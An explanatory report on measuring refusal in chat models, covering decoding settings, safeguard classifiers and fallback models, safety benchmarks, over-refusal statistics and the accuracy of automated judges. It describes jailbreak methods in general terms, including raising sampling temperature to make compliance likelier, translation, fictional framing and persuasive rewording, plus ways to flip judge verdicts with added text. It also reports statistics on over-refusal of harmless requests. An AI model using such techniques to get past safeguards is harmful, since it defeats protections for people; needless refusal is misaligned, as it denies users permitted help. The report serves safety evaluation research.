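# Refusal in Chat Models: How It Is Measured and Whether It Survives Adversarial Decoding

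## What are refusal, safety alignment and decoding?

A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, such as explaining how to build a weapon or writing an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details. Refusals of this kind come mostly from safety alignment, training that makes a model decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content. (Researchers also use "alignment" for the broader aim of making AI systems do what people want.) Developers and outside testers check the result by sending the model a set of harmful requests and measuring the share it declines, called the refusal rate. People often quote this rate as a summary of how safe a model is.

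A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text, and chance plays a part, so the same request sent twice can get two different responses. How much they differ depends partly on decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. A model can refuse a request under one decoding procedure and comply with it under another.

### How a language model writes an answer

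Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model outputs this whole set of probabilities, and choosing a token from it is a separate decision, so Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against describing the process as predicting the best next word. The chosen token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the chosen token is one that marks the end.

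The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a request $c$ and an answer made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the request and everything written so far, so an early token shifts the odds of all the later ones. The product also shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If an answer has a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 90%, its overall probability is about 1 in 38,000. Any exact answer, even an ordinary one, is therefore very improbable, and a tester can learn little about safety from its probability alone.

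The total over all harmful answers is more useful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, work with this quantity, the harm probability of a request: the chance that one sampled answer to it is harmful. Written as a sum over every possible answer $x$, it is

$$\sum_{x} P(x \mid c)\, h(x, c)$$

where $h$ is 1 if a judge counts the answer as harmful and 0 if not. A judge can be a word list, a classifier, another language model or a person. The number depends on the judge as well as on the model, and also on the decoding procedure, because decoding changes $P$.

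### From base model to chat model

In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in this training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is true. The objective has no term for harm either, so a base model that receives a dangerous question continues the text, perhaps with an answer or with more questions of the same sort.

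To make a chat model, developers first train a base model on supervised examples, which are conversations with prewritten good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the chat model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips this second model and trains the chat model to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

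All of this training changes the model's weights, and therefore its probabilities, but does not add a rule that forbids a sentence. The last step of the model's computation is a function called softmax, which turns a score for each token into a probability that is never exactly zero. Safety alignment can therefore make a harmful answer extremely improbable, but not impossible. Training may also produce only shallow alignment, in which the probabilities change mainly over the first few tokens of an answer.

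### Decoding settings

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. It is deterministic, so the same request always gets the same answer, which makes it convenient for testing. However, picking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable answer overall, and the text tends to repeat itself.

An alternative is to draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but that has a defect too. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared decoding methods on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Searching for high-probability text produced endless repetition, while plain random drawing produced incoherent text. They traced the incoherence to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together have enough probability to matter. Aboulalaâ calculates that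 if the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, which the model then builds on.

Practical systems therefore reshape the probabilities before drawing. One way is temperature, a number $T$ that divides every score before softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u / T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most probable tokens, and near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

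Raising the temperature can make a refusal less likely. Suppose the first token of an answer can only be one that begins a refusal, with a score of 5, or one that begins to comply, with a score of 0. At temperature 1, the complying token has probability $1/(e^{5}+1)$, or about 0.7%. At temperature 2, the scores shrink to 2.5 and 0, and the probability rises to $1/(e^{2.5}+1)$, or about 7.6%. The complying token is now about eleven times as likely, although the weights and the request are unchanged. Greedy decoding would always choose the refusing token. No temperature would bring the complying token above 50%, because raising the temperature narrows the gap between the two probabilities without reversing their order.

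The example is simplified. A real vocabulary has many tokens that could begin a refusal or an answer, and a model that starts to answer may still refuse a sentence later.

Top-k and top-p sampling exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and samples from them. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. This set is smaller when probability is concentrated on fewer tokens, and they report that it ranges from one token to about a thousand.

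These settings interact. In the two-token example with $p$ at 0.95, the refusing token has 99.3% of the probability at temperature 1, so it fills the nucleus alone and the complying token cannot be sampled. At temperature 2 the refusing token has only 92.4%, so the complying token stays in the nucleus and keeps its 7.6%. Truncation can thus reduce a token's probability to exactly zero, which safety training cannot do, but the zero depends on the decoding procedure and can be undone by changing it.

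### Adversarial decoding and adversarial prompting

Adversarial decoding means changing how text is drawn from a model, while keeping the request the same, to get an answer the model would normally refuse. Adversarial prompting rewrites or disguises the request and leaves the decoding method unchanged. Most of what people call "jailbreaking" is adversarial prompting. Angell and colleagues observe that safety research has also concentrated on prompting, with testers searching for inputs that bring out harmful text and then sampling one or a few answers for each. Repeating a request under fixed settings is neither, because it changes only the number of samples.

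In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) formally ask whether, for a given model, request and decoding procedure, any answer that a judge counts as a successful jailbreak has a probability above some threshold. Because an answer becomes less probable as it gets longer, they set the threshold relative to the probability of a typical answer of the same length.

The question is easy to answer for greedy decoding, since there is only one answer to inspect. It is very hard for sampling. With ten candidate tokens at each step, an answer of just 20 tokens can take $10^{20}$ forms, far too many to check. Most jailbreak tests use only greedy decoding, according to Lin and colleagues, while deployed systems generally sample. Such a test examines only one of the model's possible answers, and quite possibly one that no user will ever see.

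### Who controls decoding

Decoding is done by ordinary software after the model has computed its probabilities, so whoever runs the model controls it. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen and run them on their own machine. They can then read every probability, ignore the developer's recommended settings, and use any decoding procedure, including one they write themselves. They can also retrain the model.

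The user of a hosted model sends text to a company's servers, gets text back, and can adjust only the settings the company exposes, which are very few for recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes an earlier arrangement in which developers could set temperature and top-p and see token log probabilities, but only with the model's reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports none of these three options, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

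Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has also restricted decoding settings. Its migration guide for Claude Opus 5 states that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns an error, as it already did on Opus 4.7. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, states that the model accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99, or no value. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* add that on Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, trying to write the opening words of the model's answer can also return an error. However, the same notes show that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default sampling settings.

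So adversarial decoding is mainly a problem for models with downloadable weights. If a hosted service would reject the settings used to test these models, the results do not apply directly to that service. Users of the service can still reword a request or send it again.

### Refusals by the model and blocks around it

Hosted services also use safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and can block or reroute them. A block can look much like a refusal to a user, but the classifier has its own training and errors.

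Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes Claude's own refusals from those made by a classifier. When Claude declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier steps in, the response carries a machine-readable marker with the value "refusal", and may contain no text or break off partway through an answer. A tester who searches responses for apologetic phrases would catch Claude's own refusals but could miss all of the classifier's. A tester who counts only the marker would miss Claude's own refusals.

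Some requests are also blocked for reasons other than danger. The categories in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyberattacks and biological harm, but also requests that could help build competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, and attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic says that benign cybersecurity, life-science and machine-learning work can trigger several of these categories. Declining a harmless request is over-refusal, though in these cases the chat model may have had no part in the decision.

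If a developer has turned the option on, the service passes a blocked request to another Claude model and returns that model's answer instead of a refusal. For instance, a request that the cybersecurity classifier on Opus 5 blocks can go to Opus 4.8. Later requests in the same conversation may then skip the original model for about an hour. The response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a tester who doesn't check the name could attribute one model's behaviour to another.

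None of this applies to a person who runs downloaded weights, unless they install a classifier themselves. Otherwise, the only refusals they get come from the model itself.

### Refusal, harm and capability

Tests of refusal tend to run together three questions that can have different answers for the same model and the same request.

A model refuses when its response declines the request. A response can decline in its first sentence and still supply the dangerous details in its third.

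Whether an answer is harmful depends on its content. A model that agrees to explain how to make a poison and then writes nonsense has not refused, but it has done little harm. The harm probability counts harmful answers, not missing refusals.

*Could the model give a harmful answer at all?* A useful answer compares the model with one that never learned the capability. Softmax gives every token some probability, so even a model that had learned no chemistry would produce a correct recipe by luck, given enough tries. Safety training has removed the capability if it leaves the model about as unable as that one, and has only suppressed it if the capability is still in the weights but unlikely to appear. Decoding helps distinguish the two because it adds nothing to the model. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) makes this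 point about temperature, which changes how widely decoding explores the model's probabilities but not what the model knows.

On this last question, Lin and colleagues note that a harmful answer found by their search proves the model can produce it under the stated conditions, but a search that finds none doesn't rule one out, because it has covered only the answers it reached.

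## How is a refusal rate computed and reported?

To compute a refusal rate, a tester chooses a set of requests and fixes the decoding procedure and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The model generates one or more responses to each request, a judge labels every response, and the refusal rate is the average of those labels. Choices at each step can change the result, and readers can't recover them from the final percentage alone.

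### From requests to a percentage

On December 3, 2026, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published a test of 15 models with downloadable weights. It tested them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks as well as writing text. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each model every request five times in a sandbox with no network connection, and used other models to judge whether it had helped. On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs.

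The general calculation is short. With $N$ requests and $k$ responses to each, the measured refusal rate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x_{ij}, c_i), \qquad x_{ij} \sim P_D(\,\cdot \mid s, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is a request, $s$ is the system prompt, $D$ is the decoding procedure, and $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th response to request $i$. The function $r$ is 1 if the judge counts the response as a refusal and 0 if not. Arena's test used $N = 735$ requests and $k = 5$ responses per request, for a total of 3,675 responses per model and about 55,000 across all models.

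Every symbol on the right-hand side stands for a decision. One is the mix of requests, which can change the overall rate even when the models stay the same. Arena's models complied with 18.9% of the fraud requests but only 11.6% of the cyberattack requests. If four fifths of a test set were fraud requests and the rest cyberattack requests, the overall compliance rate would be 17.4%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 13.1%. A tester can avoid this by averaging within each category first and then across categories, but that gives a category with ten requests as much influence as one with three hundred.

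The system prompt matters because companies usually add their own instructions to a model before selling it as a product. A test with no system prompt measures the bare model, which may refuse more or less than the product does. Decoding affects $k$ as well as the responses. Greedy decoding needs only one response per request, but under sampling the tester must decide how many to draw and how to combine them. The formula averages them, but a tester can also measure how often a model complies at least once. Arena's models did so for 28.8% of requests over five tries (a later section covers repeated requests).

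The refusal rate also depends on how each run is labelled. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before eventually refusing. A judge that read only the closing message would count these as refusals. Arena's judges looked at whether the model had helped, so a model that tried to help and failed presumably counts the same as one that declined. The remaining 85% or so of runs are therefore not all strictly refusals. Judges also make plain mistakes, which the next section measures.

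Even after these choices are made, the refusal rate is an estimate. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, warns in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the evaluator model, and varying responses to the same prompt. The uncertainty from the choice of prompts is easy to approximate. If a model refuses 95% of a random sample of 400 requests, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 2 percentage points. Drawing more responses to the same requests would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from which requests were sampled.

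### The main request sets

Testers usually start from an existing set of requests. For several years the most common was AdvBench (2023), which has about 500 short, plainly harmful instructions, many of them close variants of one another. StrongREJECT (2024) has 313 questions in six categories and a scoring method that accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is, so a vague answer gets a low harm score even if the model agreed to help.

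HarmBench covers a wider range, including cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. The version in Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* has 400 requests, with results for 81 models. The original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and labels the responses with its own classifier. The 81 models' results come from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that sends each request directly and uses a different classifier. A model could score high on the leaderboard and much lower in the original evaluation, because the attacks are designed to break refusals.

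The AIMS Lab also lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning that current models do so well on it that their scores barely differ. Newer prompt sets are harder. For *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, so the judge checks for particular dangerous content instead of forming a general impression.

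*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Developers who did report safety results chose narrow and idiosyncratic sets of benchmarks. Kaiyom and colleagues proposed a standard collection of five and ran it on 24 models, which at least prevents developers from choosing the benchmarks themselves.

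Adding more benchmarks may not add much information, however. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models, using the kind of statistical methods used to design school exams. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strict they were about refusing, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's full score. High refusal rates on five similar benchmarks may therefore provide little more evidence than a high rate on one.

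### Over-refusal

A high refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the same model's refusal rate on harmless ones. A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would refuse 100% of harmful requests, but it would be useless because it would also refuse every harmless one.

XSTest is a small test of whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are of this kind and 200 are unsafe lookalikes. One harmless prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model that refuses whenever it sees words like "kill" will do well on the unsafe prompts and badly on the harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists this set as saturated too. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts of a kind that models tend to refuse, including roughly 1,000 especially difficult ones, and 600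 harmful prompts to catch models that answer everything.

It helps if the harmful and harmless requests cover the same subjects. Otherwise, a model that refuses every question about chemistry and answers every question about cooking could look well balanced if the harmful set is all chemistry and the harmless set is all cooking. FORTRESS addresses this by pairing each adversarial prompt with a benign one. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, notes that other over-refusal tests are often separate from jailbreak tests.

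Even with a low over-refusal rate, most of a model's refusals can be mistakes, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful, and that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would refuse 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven refusals would be mistakes.

### What developers report

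OpenAI has largely moved away from the plain refusal rate. The main measure for harmful requests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions don't break OpenAI's policies. This equals 100% minus the harmful-response rate, with harm defined by those policies. A model passes if it declines the dangerous part of a question and answers the rest. OpenAI's card for an earlier model called a similar measure "not_unsafe". OpenAI also plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in both.

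The requests come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, conversations that represent difficult examples from real use. OpenAI introduced them because models had nearly saturated its older tests. It built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average traffic. This selection also affects comparisons between models. If a company collects requests that its old model failed on, a new model that is equally safe but fails on different requests will score better on them.

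OpenAI gives a similar warning about its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which guards against Astra having learned only one attacker's style. OpenAI does report refusals for this set, with 95% confidence intervals.

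In a separate account of Astra's cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI states that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests the model did not refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. If these prompts were also written against older models, part of that gap comes from how OpenAI made the test.

The system card also includes a much stricter measure, in which attackers hold conversations with the model and adapt to its answers. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model can refuse nearly every attempt and still score badly when $n$ is large, so readers need to know $n$ to interpret the score.

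OpenAI tests the model's responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks without the safeguard classifiers that would surround it in use. The results therefore measure safety training, and probably underestimate how hard it is to get harmful help from the product.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it published a different kind of figure, saying that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The company said the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests because it had tuned them conservatively. The denominator is all sessions, nearly all of them presumably innocent. The figure doesn't show what share of harmful requests the safeguards stop, or how many of the interventions were errors. It is useful mainly to customers who want to know how often they will run into a block.

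Outside testers use other units. The security company Gray Swan, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, reports the chance that a jailbreak attack succeeds within one attempt. It keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Its attacks designed to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Lower scores are better on this scale, unlike on most of OpenAI's.

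### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines both kinds of refusal error in one number. The index draws on five evaluations (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

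The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as offensive hacking, child safety, and chemical and biological weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. These exclusions make the labels easier to defend, but a high score does not show how a model handles borderline requests, on which reasonable people and developers disagree.

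Each model's score is a mean of its refusal rate on harmful requests, $R$, and its compliance rate on harmless ones, $C$, with more weight on refusals. The simplest mean of this type is

$$S = wR + (1 - w)C, \qquad w > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For example, if such a score gave a weight of two thirds to refusing harmful requests and one third to answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would get $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 90 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 60 = 80$. A model that refuses 80% and answers 80% would also get 80, although it lets through twice as many harmful requests and turns away half as many harmless ones. A buyer might have strong reasons to prefer one model over the other despite their equal scores.

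The type of mean also affects the score. With this weight, an arithmetic mean would give a model that refuses everything 67 out of 100. A weighted harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the two rates and inverts the result, would give it zero. It would also lower the 90-and-60 model's score from 80 to about 77 and leave the 80-and-80 model at 80. Anyone who uses a composite score should therefore look at the two rates behind it.

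Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It aims to imitate what a motivated person could do, and such a person can leave out the classifier only when running downloaded weights.

This is a sensible way to compare the obstacles a misuser would face, but a poor way to compare safety training, because a proprietary model may also be protected by a classifier that the open-weight model lacks. OpenAI tests its models without those safeguards, so its own figures for a model and those used for the model's index score would describe different systems, even if the requests were identical.

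### When another model answers

Classifiers raise a further problem when the service passes a blocked request to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble this caused testers of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than the current Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's own apps, requests that the classifiers flagged went automatically to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. The fallback was optional for requests sent through the API.

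Testers measuring Fable 5's capability disagreed about how to score the tasks it refused. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back to Opus 4.8, and it included those answers in a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall index score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 therefore accounted for nearly 38 points of the higher GPQA Diamond score.

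Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate results for tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. The pass rate was 22.8% for Fable 5 alone, 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. This separates the two models' work, but the groups contain different tasks, so some of the difference in pass rates may reflect task difficulty.

The same choices arise for refusal rates, except that a block counts as a success in a safety test rather than a failure, as it would in a capability test. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a service. The classifier blocks 60, which go to a fallback model that refuses 48 of them. The other 40 reach the main model, which refuses 30.

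| Treatment of the 60 blocked requests | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every block as a refusal | (60 + 30) / 100 | 90% |
| Label the fallback model's response | (48 + 30) / 100 | 78% |
| Leave them out | 30 / 40 | 75% |

The middle row is closest to what a user of the service would experience, since 22 of the 100 requests get through. The top row would be right if the tester had left the fallback off. Ubicloud, a cloud company that publishes its own safety scores, follows the bottom row. It excludes prompts that the provider blocked before the model saw them and reports them separately, to avoid crediting the model with the provider's filtering.

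Excluding the 60 blocked requests changes the test, because the 40 that the classifier let through are likely to be less obviously harmful. The main model might have refused nearly all of the blocked requests, in which case 75% underestimates the effect of its safety training. Checking this would require running the model on all 100 requests with the classifier off, which for a hosted model usually only the developer can do.

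## How accurately are responses labelled?

Programs assign nearly all of the labels used to calculate refusal rates. Testers use four kinds of judge: lists of refusal phrases, classifiers trained on labelled examples, general language models that follow written instructions, and people. The choice of judge can affect the result more than the choice of model under test. In an October 2026 comparison, the success rate of one attack was 96.0% when judged with a phrase list and 2.7% when judged with a language model.

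A judge's accuracy, the share of its labels that are right, hides the direction of its mistakes. Suppose that a judge looks for harmful responses. It can flag a harmful response (a true positive, $TP$), flag a harmless one (a false positive, $FP$), miss a harmful one (a false negative, $FN$) or correctly pass a harmless one (a true negative, $TN$). Three measures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

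Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. Low precision makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while low recall makes it look safer. The same measures work for a judge that flags refusals, except that missed refusals make a model look less safe. In practice, the people who label a sample of responses decide which ones count as harmful.

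### Word lists

The simplest judge searches each response for a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A response that contains one counts as a refusal, and any other response counts as an answer. This method takes almost no compute and always gives the same label to the same text. But a model can decline in words that aren't on the list, or apologise and then answer in full. It can also write nonsense, which counts as an answer because it contains no refusal phrase.

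*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors on 200 responses from 32 models asked to design toxic proteins. Two people labelled every response, agreeing on 90.5% and settling the rest by discussion. The final labels were 94 refusals and 106 other responses. Quan and colleagues then compared these labels with those produced by a 31-phrase list from HarmBench, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), and a classifier from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals.

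| Judge | Accuracy | Precision for refusals | Recall for refusals | Refusal rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 77.5% | 93.0% | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 97.7% | 89.4% | 43.0% |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 90.0% | 87.0% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| People | | | | 47.0% |

The last column is calculated from the counts behind the other three. The word list was nearly always right when it labelled a response as a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A tester who relied on it would have reported a refusal rate of 28.5% instead of 47%.

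The classifier made more mistakes than GPT-4o, but its refusal rate is slightly closer to the rate from human labels. It missed 7 refusals and wrongly counted 13 other responses as refusals, and these errors partly cancel. A judge can therefore give nearly the right rate while mislabelling many responses. How much the errors cancel also depends on how often the model refuses. If it never refused, there would be no missed refusals to offset the false ones.

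Another study, *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025), found that word matching agreed closely with human labels on 3,600 answers from four models. The refusal rate was 44.8% by word matching and 42.7% by human labelling. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two sets of labels match completely, averaged 0.949, compared with 0.54 for the word list in Quan and colleagues' test.

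The likely explanation is that these responses were much easier to label. Tan and colleagues asked factual questions, half of which had no correct answer. For example, a question might ask who edited one work and acted in another when nobody had done both. They told the models to answer in at most one sentence, or to return a fixed "none" marker if there was no suitable answer. "Refusal" here meant responding that a question had no answer, and the models had been given a standard way to do it. Refusal is harder to label in a long response to a dangerous request, where a model can decline in many ways, or decline one part and answer another.

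Even in Tan and colleagues' test, agreement between the word list and human labels varied. For Mistral, one of the four models, the figure was 47.3% by the word list and 41.2% by human labelling. High agreement on one model and one format is therefore weak evidence that a list will work on other models or formats.

### Classifiers and language models

A trained classifier is usually a language model that developers have trained further on responses with human labels, until it does little except output a label or a score. It is cheap to run on thousands of responses. Its weakness is that it may do badly on text unlike its training examples, such as a new attack that makes models write in an odd style. (Toxicity classifiers, which score offensive language, have their own problems and a section of their own.)

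The alternative is to give a general language model the request, the response and written instructions. A tester can change the instructions without any training, and can ask for more than a yes or no. The StrongREJECT instructions ask for three things: whether the response refuses, how specific it is, and how convincing it is. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the published score as

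$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. Any refusal scores 0. For other responses, subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(4 + 3 - 2)/8 = 0.625$. A vaguer one with ratings of 2 and 3 scores 0.375. If the tester counts scores above 0.5 as harmful, only the first response is labelled harmful, although neither is a refusal.

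The instructions count a response as a refusal if it contains no information that would help the user, even if the model never declined. Nonsense is therefore labelled a refusal, whereas a word list would count it as a success. However, the score has no term for whether the information is correct, so a confident, detailed recipe could score 1 even if it is useless.

The accuracy of either kind of judge depends heavily on the particular model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses from the HarmBench project. Three people had labelled each response as harmful or not, and the majority label was "harmful" for about 45% of the responses. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the other three were small general models given a short instruction to answer yes or no.

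| Judge | Precision | Recall | Harmful-response rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last column is the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. A tester could report that 53% of the same 596 responses were harmful, or that 3% were. The two Qwen models have very high precision because they flag few responses, and nearly all of those are harmful.

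Gao's results are not a fair comparison of classifiers and language models in general. The HarmBench classifier had an advantage because the project collected these responses to validate it. The three language models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. GPT-4o's 94% accuracy in Quan and colleagues' test suggests that a larger model can do much better, though GPT-4o only had to identify refusals, which is easier than judging whether a response is dangerous.

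A judge that only reads text cannot detect some kinds of harm. For example, it can do little more than guess whether a protein sequence is toxic. Quan and colleagues also used specialised biology software to check whether the protein sequences in the responses were plausible toxins. The best language-model judge detected only 17.5% of the sequences that the software flagged. The software's results are predictions, because nobody made or tested the proteins.

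Harmless text around harmful content can also change a judge's verdict. Gao added such text to responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. For the three language models, at least one addition reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the classifier. The 100% comes from the weakest judge, which had flagged only 16 harmful responses. A single refusal sentence at the start reversed 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts. Chat models sometimes apologise before complying, so this weakness could affect ordinary tests too. When Gao used the classifier's weights to search for text that would mislead it, 21 of 30 verdicts changed.

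### One experiment with three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared three types of automatic judge on responses to jailbreak attacks. They applied eight published jailbreak methods to 50 AdvBench requests on three small models with downloadable weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), which gave 150 combinations of request and model for each method. The judges were a refusal word list, a trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions and a threshold of 0.5. When a method produced several responses to a request, the attack counted as a success if at least one of them succeeded.

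| Requests | Word list | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Placed in a fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Reworded to be persuasive | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight methods, on average | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unmodified | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight methods under the word list and the classifier, and last under the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the word list does not label it a refusal. It also gives no help, so it is labelled a refusal under the StrongREJECT instructions. The 96.0% therefore comes largely from responses that translated the request instead of answering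 it.

The classifier found no successes among the 150 fictional stories, while the third judge found 56, so the third judge was not consistently stricter than the others. The researchers had no human labels for the individual responses, so they could not tell which judge was right in these cases or calculate precision and recall.

The third judge, Qwen3-30B, may also be unreliable. It wrote the persuasive rewordings that it later helped to evaluate, and under its scores they were the most successful method. On Vicuna it counted all 50 persuasive requests as successes, while even the word list counted only 46. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B in this role, and checks of the original StrongREJECT judge do not apply to it because that judge used a different model. Nguyen and colleagues add that the code for rescaling the scores still needs verification. They ran the experiment only once and claim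 no statistical significance.

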